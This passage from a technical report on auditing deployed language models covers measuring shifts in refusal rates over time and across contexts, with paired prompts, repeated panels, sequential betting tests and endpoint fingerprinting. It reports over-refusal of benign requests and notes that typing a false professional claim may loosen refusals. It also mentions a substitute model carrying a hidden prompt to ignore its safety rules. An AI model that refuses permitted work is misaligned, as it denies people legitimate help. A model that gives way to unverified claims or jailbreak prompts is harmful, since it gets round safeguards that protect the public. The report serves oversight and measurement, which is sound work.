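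The refusal rate for borderline requests had more room to rise. A purely general increase in caution would have raised it from 91.5% to about 99%, but it reached only 96.2%. This hints at some real loss in the ability to tell borderline requests from benign ones. However, the evidence is weak, because the only borderline requests that Anthropic's models ever answered were five about writing scripts.

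J also depends on which requests the auditor treats as harmful. The dual-use requests in RefusalBench had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them all isn't obviously right. When the researchers used the 15 plainly harmful requests instead, J for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.13 to 0.92.

### Changing what came before

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* uses context pairs in which the final request stays the same and the earlier turns differ. In a well-known human experiment, people agreed to a small favour more often after refusing a large one. The study tested this on nine models with 60 small requests, each asking for one critical opinion about a type of institution. Each request appeared in four conditions: with no earlier turns, after the model had answered a harmless question on the same topic, after it had refused an unrelated large request,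 and after it had refused a larger version of the same request. The experiment ran each combination ten times.

| Small requests answered | Nothing before | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing a larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
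| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

The unrelated-refusal figures come from a second run, in which the rates with nothing before were within about two points of those shown.

Refusing a larger request first more than doubled Opus 5's answer rate and nearly stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro from answering at all. In the second run, Opus 5's answer rate was 27.2% with no earlier request, 44.0% after it refused an unrelated request, and 65.5% after it refused the larger version. The unrelated refusal made it possible to separate two effects. About 17 points of the 38-point increase came from having refused something, and about 21 came from the user's retreat to a smaller version of the same request.

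A boundary that gives way during a conversation is therefore an effect of context. A transcript in which Opus 5 refuses a large request and then grants a smaller one shows the model's normal behaviour that day, not a loosening. Such effects can still distort a log. If the share of users who open with too large a request rose from 10% to 50%, the answer rate for the small request would rise by about 15 percentage points on Opus 5 and fall by about 9 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even if neither company changed its policy.

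The effect doesn't extend to all requests. The 60 items came from one narrow family, and the study kept only items that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts. On refused requests from public safety tests, no model became clearly more willing after refusing a larger version. Most of those requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. When the study rewrote 265 of them as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models consistently answered 263. This rewriting changes the request and not the context, so it can't show whether the policy treats different users differently.

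Earlier turns also complicate date pairs, because they include the system's own replies. If the auditor reruns the whole conversation in April, the system may word its first refusal differently, which changes the context of the final request. Through an API, the auditor can usually supply the January turns word for word and let the system write only the last reply. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026), a study of models that approve or deny customers' requests, reuses stored first turns in this way when it compares defences. A full rerun is still useful, but it measures the conversation as a whole, not r for the final request.

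### Changing who is asking

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how much naming an identity in the prompt affects whether models refuse harmless tasks. They used 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, 16 open-weight models, three tasks and nine phrasings. One task asked the model to rate how offensive a person of a given identity would find a text. Testing every combination would have taken too many prompts, so they used a balanced random sample.

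The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing. In the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of prompts with a persona, and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. The refusal rate, averaged over the models and the two sensitive tasks, was 14.7% for a Black persona and 4.2% for an able-bodied one. Persona effects were generally smaller in newer models, although Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma models.

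Two of the models form a crossed table in which only one context loosened:

| Refusals in the offensiveness task | With a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% |

A test without personas would have found no difference between these versions. The exact figures are less certain, because the researchers identified refusals by matching opening phrases and didn't check the labels by hand. One of those phrases is "no," which could also be a proper answer to some of their prompts.

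These personas also describe someone other than the user. The model had to predict how that person would respond, and it may refuse because the task involves stereotyping, whoever is asking. Asking a system to answer as a Muslim therefore doesn't show an auditor how it treats Muslim users.

RefusalBench includes a smaller test in which the system prompt described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of benign requests with that description and 41.7% with the standard prompt. RefusalBench describes this as a real effect and says that the confidence intervals don't overlap, but the intervals it reports do overlap (49.0% to 72.9% and 30.1% to 54.3%). The comparison used only 12 benign requests, five times each, so as few as three requests could account for the entire difference. The result is a reason not to assume that credentials make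 a system more lenient, but it is weak evidence that they make it stricter.

### Edits that change more than one thing

A context pair is most useful when its two halves differ only in the feature being tested, but such edits are hard to make. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) tried to change one feature at a time in 50 requests per feature, and kept only the edits that left the other important features unchanged. It kept 32 for the type of request, 32 for the facts to be hidden, 39 for the requester's motivation and 13 for the stated goal, so 84 of the 200 edits failed the check.

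Changing the stated goal from misleading people to improving a document reduced refusals only from 44.2% to 41%. With 13 requests, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Asking whether an action was acceptable, instead of asking for help with it, raised refusals from 52% to 88%. This effect was much larger, but it came from a different request.

Adding "I am a nurse" to a question states an occupation, but it also makes the question longer, more personal and more medical. An auditor can test for these side effects by using a control edit of similar length, such as "I am a carpenter", and by trying several wordings of each role. If every nurse wording lowers the refusal rate and no carpenter wording does, the occupation is a reasonable explanation.

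This problem is less serious if the auditor sends exactly the same two texts in January and April, because any side effects of the edit are then present at both dates. An imperfect edit can still lead to a wrong explanation of why the system treats the two texts differently, but each text remains a valid test of whether the system's refusal rate for that text changed.

A request that leaves out the user's occupation still isn't neutral, because the way it's written carries information about who might be asking. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares user profiles that state an identity with prompts that signal it only through dialect. If an auditor writes the "anonymous" requests in careful English, the results may not hold for people who write differently.

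### A claim is not a credential

An auditor who types "I am a nurse" measures the effect of the claim, which may differ from how the system treats actual nurses. *The Follow-Up Effect* separates the two by giving the model a sheet of verified facts and, separately, a note in the customer's own words. Only the note changes between conditions. In one, the customer adds a fact that would meet the missing requirement, and in another, the customer claims that a supervisor has already approved the request. Because the verified facts stay the same, an approval that relies on the note is a mistake by the model.

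In an ordinary chat, nothing marks a user's claim to be a nurse as unverified, and the system may or may not treat it as true. A real nurse might also have a verified account, a history of medical questions or access through a hospital's own software. If the company loosened its policy only for verified professionals, an auditor who just claimed to be a nurse would see no change. But if typing the claim does lower refusals of harmful requests, anyone willing to lie can benefit from the looser policy.

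## Repeating a fixed set of requests over time

To compare two dates, an auditor needs replies collected before the change, because it is usually impossible to collect them afterwards. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested how often models try to persuade people of harmful things. While the researchers were designing the test, Google twice changed the Gemini versions it offered through its cloud service and withdrew earlier ones. On two of the worst topics, physical violence and the sexual assault of minors, the last version's rate of attempted persuasion was about 50 percentage points lower than that of the earlier ones. The researchers could measure that drop only because they had tested each version while it was available.

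In a *panel*, the auditor plans for this by sending a fixed set of requests now and repeating it at later dates. When the system changes, the auditor already has the first half of every date pair.

### What has to stay the same

The text of each request, the system prompt, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the access path and the judge must stay the same on every date. Even a sensible fix partway through can make the results hard to compare. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, which asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles every two weeks. GPT-4.1 refused 166 articles in its first run, and length was a stated reason in 103 of those refusals. From 15 August 2025, the researchers shortened such articles and sent them again. Some then went through, so the measured refusal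 rate could have fallen that day without any change in GPT-4.1. An auditor who has to change the procedure should run the old and new versions side by side on at least one date.

Some drift remains even when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan found that measurements of one unmodified model varied by up to about three points between servers, and warns against treating differences of that size as real. An auditor can check for this by also testing a model that can't have changed, such as one with public weights running on the auditor's own computer. If its refusal rate moves too, the procedure or the judge is probably the cause.

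*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) had a rough version of this safeguard. It compared its October 2025 tests with another benchmark's August results for the same API names. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, and roughly the reverse in October. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes it less likely that a difference in procedure explains the GPT-5 result.

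Besides several replies to each request, a panel needs a *control set* of harmless requests that the system should always answer. An early study that lacked anything similar shows most clearly why.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same 100 sensitive questions, which the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. GPT-4 clearly tightened, but it is doubtful that GPT-3.5 loosened, because the net change was only six questions. If six questions went from unanswered to answered and none went the other way, the exact p-value is 0.03, but if seven went one way and one the other, it is 0.07.

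The researchers also measured some of the random variation by giving each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice. On the repeat, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed, compared with 27% between the two versions. OpenAI offered both versions through its API at the time, so the study compared frozen versions, like the later comparison of Claude Opus versions in RefusalBench.

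Much of GPT-4's apparent loss of mathematical skill was a change in its default guess, though many people took the study as proof that the model was getting worse. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that the mathematics test asked whether 500 numbers were prime, and all of them were, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, but they too found that the June version called almost every number composite.

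A panel made up only of dangerous requests can't distinguish a system that has become more willing to answer everything from one that has relaxed its rules on a single dangerous topic. Similarly, a test made up only of primes can't distinguish a system that recognizes primes from one that calls every number prime.

The critics also objected to the coding test, which checked whether a reply would run as it stood. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the June version scored 70%. The test was the same for both versions, but it measured the formatting of the reply as well as whether the code worked.

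### BioTIER

The best panel evidence on refusals comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 542 requests written by 15 specialists. Of these, 398 are for dangerous or dual-use biological information that models should refuse to give the general public. The other 144 are harmless controls, some of which are close to the dangerous topics, such as how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection.

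Each model received every request ten times. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if the API returned a code showing that it was refused or filtered. Otherwise, three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted on whether the reply contained the specific content the user had asked for. A partial answer counted as an answer, but general information offered instead of the requested content counted as a refusal. The three judges all agreed on about 96% of the replies they graded.

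On 2 July 2026, five to seven weeks after the first runs, the researchers tested four of the models again under the same names:

| | First run | Dangerous requests refused, first run | Refused on 2 July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 May | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 May | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 May | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 points |
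| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 points |

On the control set, no model's result changed by more than about two points. The share of Gemini's refusals that came from the API rather than the model's own text rose from none to nearly all.

The three large changes are too big to be chance. Even if we conservatively count the ten replies to each request as one observation and ignore the pairing, the changes are about four standard errors for Grok and GPT-5.5 and eight for Gemini. They were also spread across many themes and went mostly in one direction within each model. Under the same conservative assumptions, an overall change of more than about 2.6 points is unlikely for Claude Opus 4.8.

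### What the second run rules out

The requests can't explain the changes, as they might in a log, because they were the same 542 texts.

A change in the judges is unlikely to explain these shifts, though the evidence is better for Gemini than for the others. Gemini's rise came from API codes, which the three judge models never assess. The falls for GPT-5.5 and Grok depend more on the judges, which are hosted models that their companies could have updated. The control set would barely reveal a more lenient judge, because nearly all the replies there already counted as answers. Claude's stability doesn't help much either if most of its refusals are filter blocks, as RefusalBench suggests for Anthropic's models. Still, at least two of the three judges would have had to score 12% to 15% of the replies differently, when all three had agreed on 96%. The researchers could settle the question by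 having the judges rescore the May replies.

A general rise in caution is a poor explanation for Gemini's 28-point increase in refusals. If Gemini refused 1% of the control requests in May, then under the normal-curve model from signal detection theory, a general rise large enough to produce that increase would have raised the control refusal rate to about 5.7%. That rate actually changed by two points at most.

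The control set is much less informative for the two models that loosened. If GPT-5.5 also refused 1% of the harmless requests in May, a general rise in willingness would have lowered that to about 0.3%, a change too small to notice. GPT-5.5 may therefore have become more willing to answer anything that looks risky, whether or not it is dangerous. To test this, the control set would need harmless requests that the model often refuses, so that the rate has room to fall.

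### What it leaves open

The filters, the model or both may have changed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the rise in Gemini's refusal rate to new refusals at the API level, and the codes support this. A change only in how Google reports blocks is a weaker explanation, since the researchers also counted an empty reply with no visible reasoning as a refusal. But a filter that stops a reply also hides what the model would have written, so Gemini itself could have become looser behind a stricter filter. For GPT-5.5 and Grok, the drop in refusals could be due to new weights, a weaker filter or a different system prompt. Whatever the cause, each deployed system refuses less often, so it has loosened for the account SecureBio used.

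Other accounts may not have seen the same change. By July, SecureBio had sent each of these models nearly 4,000 dangerous requests. A company might respond by restricting the account, which would raise its refusal rate, or by recognising a biosecurity tester and giving it more freedom. Either response would change the context of SecureBio's requests without changing anything for the public. Running the panel from a new account on the same day would help to distinguish a change specific to SecureBio's account from one that affects everyone.

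Testing on only two dates also can't show whether a change was sudden or gradual. If xAI had moved 40% of Grok's traffic to a looser version by 2 July, the July figure would average the results from both versions. Collecting ten replies to each request might reveal the mixture if xAI routes each message at random, but not if it moves whole accounts at a time.

### Panels across model generations

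Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used a fixed set of requests to test whether models stay safe from one generation to the next. Twenty-six people wrote 726 requests, half of them with images, designed to draw out harmful replies. The researchers gave these to four models and later to four successors, and collected 82,256 human ratings of harm.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Older model | Newer model |
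|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, then 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B, then Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus, then Omni | 39% | 34% |

The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. This fits a loosening between generations, but the study is weaker evidence than BioTIER. It included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the models became more willing to answer in general or only on harmful topics. The number of raters also changed, from 17 to 12. The statistical analysis adjusts for how severe each rater is, but it can distinguish stricter raters from more harmful replies only if some people rated replies in both phases.

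The figures for the older models are also inconsistent. GPT-4o's rate on text-only requests is 4.3% in the main text and 30% in the appendix table. GPT-5's rate was 26%, so on text alone it was either far more vulnerable than GPT-4o or slightly less. The overall figures above come from the appendix, so they are uncertain too.

### How many requests a panel needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a fall in the refusal rate from 67% to 62%. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If the auditor sends different requests at each date, with one reply to each, the number needed per date is:

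n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.67 and p₂ = 0.62, the answer is about 1,430 requests at each date.

Sending the same requests both times can reduce this a great deal, because only the discordant pairs add noise. Let s be the share of pairs that are discordant and d the net fall. For McNemar's test, the number of pairs is:

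n = [1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − d²)]² / d²

If 6% of requests go from refused to answered and 1% go the other way, then s is 0.07, d is 0.05, and the auditor needs about 217 pairs. The saving shrinks as more replies change by chance:

| Design | Refused, then answered | Answered, then refused | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests at each date | – | – | 1,430 per date |
| Same requests, stable replies | 6% | 1% | 217 |
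| Same requests, less stable replies | 10% | 5% | 470 |
| Same requests, unstable replies | 15% | 10% | 780 |

The second row is realistic for a system like Claude Opus, which changed its reply in under 1% of trials between versions 4.5 and 4.6. It would be too optimistic for a model that often gives different replies to the same request. Averaging several replies per request reduces this noise, so fewer requests are needed.

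Kaplan reports the *minimum detectable drift*, the smallest change that a given test would catch 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), so halving it takes four times as many requests. For Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. If a company loosened its policy by ten points, an auditor using a set that small would probably report no change. A finding of "no change" should therefore come with a range. Kaplan uses the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval.

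### Choosing the requests

Requests near the boundary, which the system sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, are the most sensitive to a change in policy. On the normal-curve model, a shift that lowers a refusal rate from 50% to 34% would lower a rate of 99% only to 97%. An auditor would need about six times as many replies to detect that shift with requests at 99% as with requests at 50%. Larsen found that the requests a model answered more often were less stable. Requests about self-harm were the most stable, though there were only 15. A panel of blunt self-harm requests might therefore show no change even if the policy loosened for subtler ones.

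Requests that the system always answers can't reveal a loosening. BioTIER, for example, has a theme of 12 dangerous requests that most of the 52 models answered every time. Such requests are worth keeping to detect a tightening, but they make any fall in the overall refusal rate look smaller. Requests that the system always refuses should also stay in the panel, because a change in those responses would be the most serious.

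The auditor should use a pilot run to choose boundary requests and then collect new replies as the baseline, so that unusual replies in the pilot don't look like a later change of policy. A panel weighted towards the boundary exaggerates the effect on ordinary users. A ten-point fall on such a panel might be a one-point fall across all the requests people send.

An auditor who wants results for several contexts needs a large enough sample for each. With 217 requests in total, half sent as a nurse and half as an anonymous user, the auditor could detect a five-point fall in the overall refusal rate but would often miss one that affected only nurses. Detecting a fall of that size reliably in either group takes 217 requests in each. Showing that one group's refusal rate fell by five points more than the other's takes about twice as many per group, unless the auditor sends the same requests in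 both contexts and the responses tend to change together.

Responses to requests on the same theme also tend to change together, so each request adds less information. If each theme has m requests and the changes within a theme have a correlation of ρ, the required number of requests grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. BioTIER's 398 dangerous requests fall into 29 themes, about 14 per theme. Even a correlation of 0.05 would raise the required number from 217 to about 360. Adding new themes therefore helps more than adding requests to existing themes.

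### Requests the company has already seen

Any request sent through an API reaches the company, which could train on it or adjust a filter to catch it. SecureBio also offers BioTIER to developers for testing before release. If a company trained its system to refuse those 398 requests, the refusal rate on the panel might hold steady or rise while the policy loosened for similar requests outside it. This could happen unintentionally if the requests entered the company's training data with other logged conversations.

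Marshall and colleagues keep a hidden set of requests to check in future tests whether a company has adapted to the repeated panel. The auditor can write a large pool of requests at the start, divide it at random, send one batch in January and keep another unseen until July. The batches should be equally difficult apart from chance. If the refusal rate holds steady on the repeated panel but is much lower in the July batch than in the January one, the company has probably adapted to the panel.

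The new requests have no earlier replies to pair with, so detecting the five-point fall would again take about 1,430 requests per date. A practical compromise is to use the repeated panel to detect small changes and a smaller batch of unseen requests to check for large gaps. With 300 unseen requests at each date, the auditor could detect a difference of about 11 points.

### Testing many topics

AI Watchman follows 52 categories of social issues. If nothing had changed and an auditor tested each one for a change at the 5% level, two or three would appear significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 93%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives a threshold of about 0.001.

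Small categories can't meet that threshold. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, an increase of only two refusals. Even if all ten articles had gone from answered to refused, the exact p-value would have been 0.002. An auditor who cares about particular topics should choose a few beforehand and include many requests on each.

Dai and colleagues followed up a similar rise in GPT-4.1 by sending some of the articles another 100 times each. The model refused "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused the latter in the regular runs. It never refused an unrelated control article, "Skilled worker". The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased.

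The repeats are good evidence that GPT-4.1 was refusing these articles in September, but weaker evidence that refusals had increased, because there were no repeats from August. An article with a 75% refusal rate is still answered a quarter of the time, so a single earlier answer doesn't show that the rate used to be low. If the researchers had collected ten replies to each article from the start, they would have had a baseline. They could then have chosen the topic based on the first sign of a change and tested that change with new replies, without correcting for the other 51 categories.

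## Watching continuously for a change in the served system

BioTIER's two runs were weeks apart, so they couldn't show when each system changed. An auditor who runs a small panel every day could notice a loosening much sooner. But they can't just repeat McNemar's test each day on all the replies so far, because its 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test and each repeat adds to the risk. If the policy never changes and equal batches of pairs arrive each day, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five daily tests, 19% after ten, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100, and it keeps rising towards 100%. Testing only each day's new pairs is worse, because 30 independent tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm.

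### Betting on the discordant pairs

*Testing by betting* lets the auditor check for a change as often as they like. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets half of what they have on each discordant pair. If the system answers a request it used to refuse, the money is multiplied by 1.5. If it refuses a request it used to answer, the money is multiplied by 0.5. Pairs that agree change nothing. When the policy hasn't changed, the two kinds of discordant pair are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. The auditor raises the alarm if the money ever reaches 20 units.

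| Tightenings so far | Loosenings needed for an alarm | Money at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 11 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 13 | 24.3 |

The limit on false alarms comes from a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If the money starts at 1, can't go below zero and doesn't grow on average, then for any α between 0 and 1:

P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

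To see why, suppose the auditor stops on reaching 20. The average amount they end up with can't exceed the 1 unit they started with, so they can reach 20 at most one time in 20. With α = 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the auditor checks every hour for years. For this bet, the chance is between 3.3% and 5%, because a total that reaches 20 always jumps past it but stays below 30.

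The size of the bet determines which changes the auditor can detect. In the earlier example of 200 requests, 40 of the 50 discordant pairs were loosenings. At that rate, the money would reach 20 after about 17 discordant pairs on average, or roughly 70 requests. But if fewer than about 63% of the discordant pairs are loosenings, the money shrinks in the long run and the alarm may never sound. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 lower that threshold to 55% but take longer to detect a large change.

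A long period with no overall change also weakens the test. After 25 loosenings and 25 tightenings, the auditor has less than a thousandth of a unit left. If the policy began to loosen then, detecting it would take more than 50 discordant pairs instead of 17. To reduce this delay, the auditor can hold most of the money back, start a new bet with a twelfth of a unit each month, and raise the alarm when the total reaches 20 units. The total still comes from fair bets that began with 1 unit, so the 5% limit holds, and a bet that starts just as the policy loosens needs only about 30 pairs to raise the alarm.

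The auditor also needs a different old reply for each pair. Suppose the system refuses a certain request half the time, and the auditor reuses one reply saved in January, which was a refusal. Every later answer would then count as a loosening and no later reply could count as a tightening, so the bet would no longer be fair. A daily check of 20 requests therefore uses up 7,300 saved replies in a year, and the auditor has to collect them before the change.

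### A test that learns how to bet

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, extend this method to any behaviour that software can score from 0 to 1. Their test sends each prompt to both the old model and the new one and scores the two replies. A small neural network, φ, then decides how to bet on the scores. The money is multiplied by:

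S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here b is the old model's score, b′ is the new model's, and ε is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. The network's output must stay between −½ and ½ so that the money can't go below zero. After each batch, the test trains the network on all the scores so far to find the bet that would have made the money grow fastest. It then uses the network to bet on the next batch before training on that batch, which keeps the game fair. The alarm again sounds when the money reaches 20.

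The bet on discordant pairs is a simple case of this formula. If φ is ¼ for a refusal and −¼ for an answer, and ε is zero, the multiplier is 1.5 for a loosening, 0.5 for a tightening and 1 when the replies agree. The network learns its bet, so it can detect weaker changes than a fixed bet can. The learned bet can also favor a tightening, so after an alarm the auditor has to check which way the refusal rate moved.

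If the tolerance ε is zero, any lasting difference that the network can learn will eventually set off the alarm, even one too small to matter. A positive ε divides the money by slightly more than 1 at each bet, so the money can grow on average only if the difference is larger than ε. With the simple refusal bet, an ε of 0.01 tolerates a fall of two percentage points in the refusal rate.

Richter and colleagues tried the exact version of the test, with ε at zero, on toxic language. They trained the safety behaviour out of three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B), saving ten versions of each during training, and scored the replies with a commercial toxicity classifier. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. False alarms stayed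 below 5% when they compared each original model with itself using different random seeds.

They set the tolerance for a second experiment (ε = 0.0038) by measuring how much Llama 3's toxicity scores moved when they changed only its sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test detected all five versions they had trained on unrelated tasks, such as translation and tagging parts of speech. Detection fell as they raised the tolerance towards the true size of each change. For one version, three of 24 tests still raised an alarm at two tolerances larger than the estimated change. A test with a true 5% false-alarm rate would do that about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault.

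If the score is a refusal label and the context stays fixed, an alarm from this test is direct evidence that the policy changed. The researchers had the old models on their own computers, but an outside auditor of a commercial service needs either continued access to the old system or enough saved replies from it to the same prompts. The test can also miss a very narrow change, such as a hidden trigger phrase that none of the prompts contains.

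### Detecting any change at all

A cheaper approach is to ignore refusals and test whether the served system has changed in any way. Each method below sends short, harmless requests to an *endpoint*, the address where a provider serves a particular model, and compares the replies with earlier ones or with those from a reference copy.

The most sensitive signal is the probability the model gives each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the probabilities the API returns for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the auditor averages each token's log probability over many requests and compares the averages. Almost any retraining shifts nearly all of a model's weights a little, so even an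 unrelated request can reveal the change.

The researchers checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. No provider confirmed any of them. Two didn't reply, and two others said they couldn't share details. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the numbers the method requires.

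*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) achieves something similar with text alone by finding *border inputs*, prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At very low temperatures, even a tiny change can break the tie. If T is the temperature and g is the gap between the two tokens' internal scores, their odds are e^(g/T). At T = 0.001, widening the gap from 0 to 0.005 changes a 50–50 split into about 99 to 1. With an ordinary prompt, the leading token is so far ahead that the same change has no visible effect.

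The auditor finds these prompts by trial and error, sending short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping any that produce more than one first token. About three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one such prompt. In a separate trial that began earlier, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

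If the model's weights are public, the auditor can compare the service with a genuine copy run locally. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user prompts to both models, collecting one reply per prompt from the service and 100 per prompt from the local copy. The auditor then scores each reply by how highly the genuine model ranked its tokens, and finds where the service's reply to each prompt falls among the local ones. If the two models are the same, those positions should be spread evenly from lowest to highest across the prompts. Because the prompts come from real conversations, a provider would find it harder to recognise the test and treat it differently.

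Zhu and colleagues measured how often the test detected a provider that sent some share of requests to a substitute, averaged over all shares from 0% to 100%. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 when the substitute was the same model with a hidden prompt telling it to ignore its safety rules, 0.39 to 0.64 for copies with weights compressed to 4 bits, and only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit copies. False alarms alone would produce 0.05. The hidden-prompt result is encouraging for detecting a loosened safety boundary, but the test can't be used on closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude.

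*Endpoint fingerprints* also work on closed models. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents Stability Monitor, a system that samples many replies to a fixed set of prompts and records the first token of each. It compares every new fingerprint with a baseline and combines the evidence over time using a method related to the betting method. In trials on a local server, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and compressed weights at the next fingerprint, with no false alarms. Because the system keeps the same baseline until it reports a change, an unusual baseline would affect every result until then.

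A fingerprint can also identify which model is answering. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asks for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a bird" and finds which of 94 models most often gives those answers. Of 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, 92 matched their advertised model. One advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was Google's Gemma 4.

| Method | Cost | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
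| Token probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | AUC of 0.92 over many small changes |
| Border inputs | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUC of 0.90 over many small changes, and 0.87 for a single training step |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 requests per test, plus 10,000 local replies | Strong for hidden jailbreak prompts, near zero for most 8-bit copies |
| Stability Monitor | 800 short requests per fingerprint | A temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect |
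| Forty Questions | 40 short requests | Names the exact model 92.5% of the time |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. The two AUC figures for many changes come from different sets of models and aren't directly comparable. The yearly costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

### How much a service varies without changing

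All these methods depend on knowing how much an unchanged service varies. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) describes a project that ended because this variation was too large. Zhu and Zhang wanted to use a commercial Qwen model as a measuring instrument, and one of its tasks was to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem. Before the decisive test, they decided that if they resent 100 requests a day later, at least 99 had to produce the same ranking as before. Only 78 did. All 100 requests had arrived and exactly matched the originals, and the service returned the same model name and other details on both days.

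To check whether something had changed overnight, Zhu and Zhang repeated the requests five times a day on two days. Two rounds from the same day agreed on 80.5% of rankings, and two from different days agreed on 80.0%. A second series over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. The rankings therefore varied almost as much within a day as between days.

Matching a whole ranking is a strict standard, because swapping two neighbouring solutions counts as a failure. In the original 100 repeats, the model chose the same best solution 95 times. Refusal labels are coarser and should usually be more stable. Earlier studies suggest this too, since only a small share of verdicts flipped between runs at temperature 0. But an auditor who treated any difference from a saved reply as a change in the system would constantly raise false alarms.

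The service's own labels don't solve the problem. Some APIs return a code called a system fingerprint, which is supposed to identify the configuration behind a reply. Zhu and Zhang compared four providers and found same-day agreement of between 74% and 88%:

- Mistral and Qwen returned no code.
- OpenAI returned 19 different codes in one day, and replies with the same code agreed slightly less often than replies with different ones (85.4% against 88.4%).
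- DeepSeek's code never changed, yet 12% of its rankings did.

One possible cause is rounding differences from batching requests. Zhu and Zhang ran an open model on a server designed to prevent these differences. Its rankings agreed 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was busy. This shows that load can produce about as much variation as they saw in the commercial services, though they don't claim it was the cause there.

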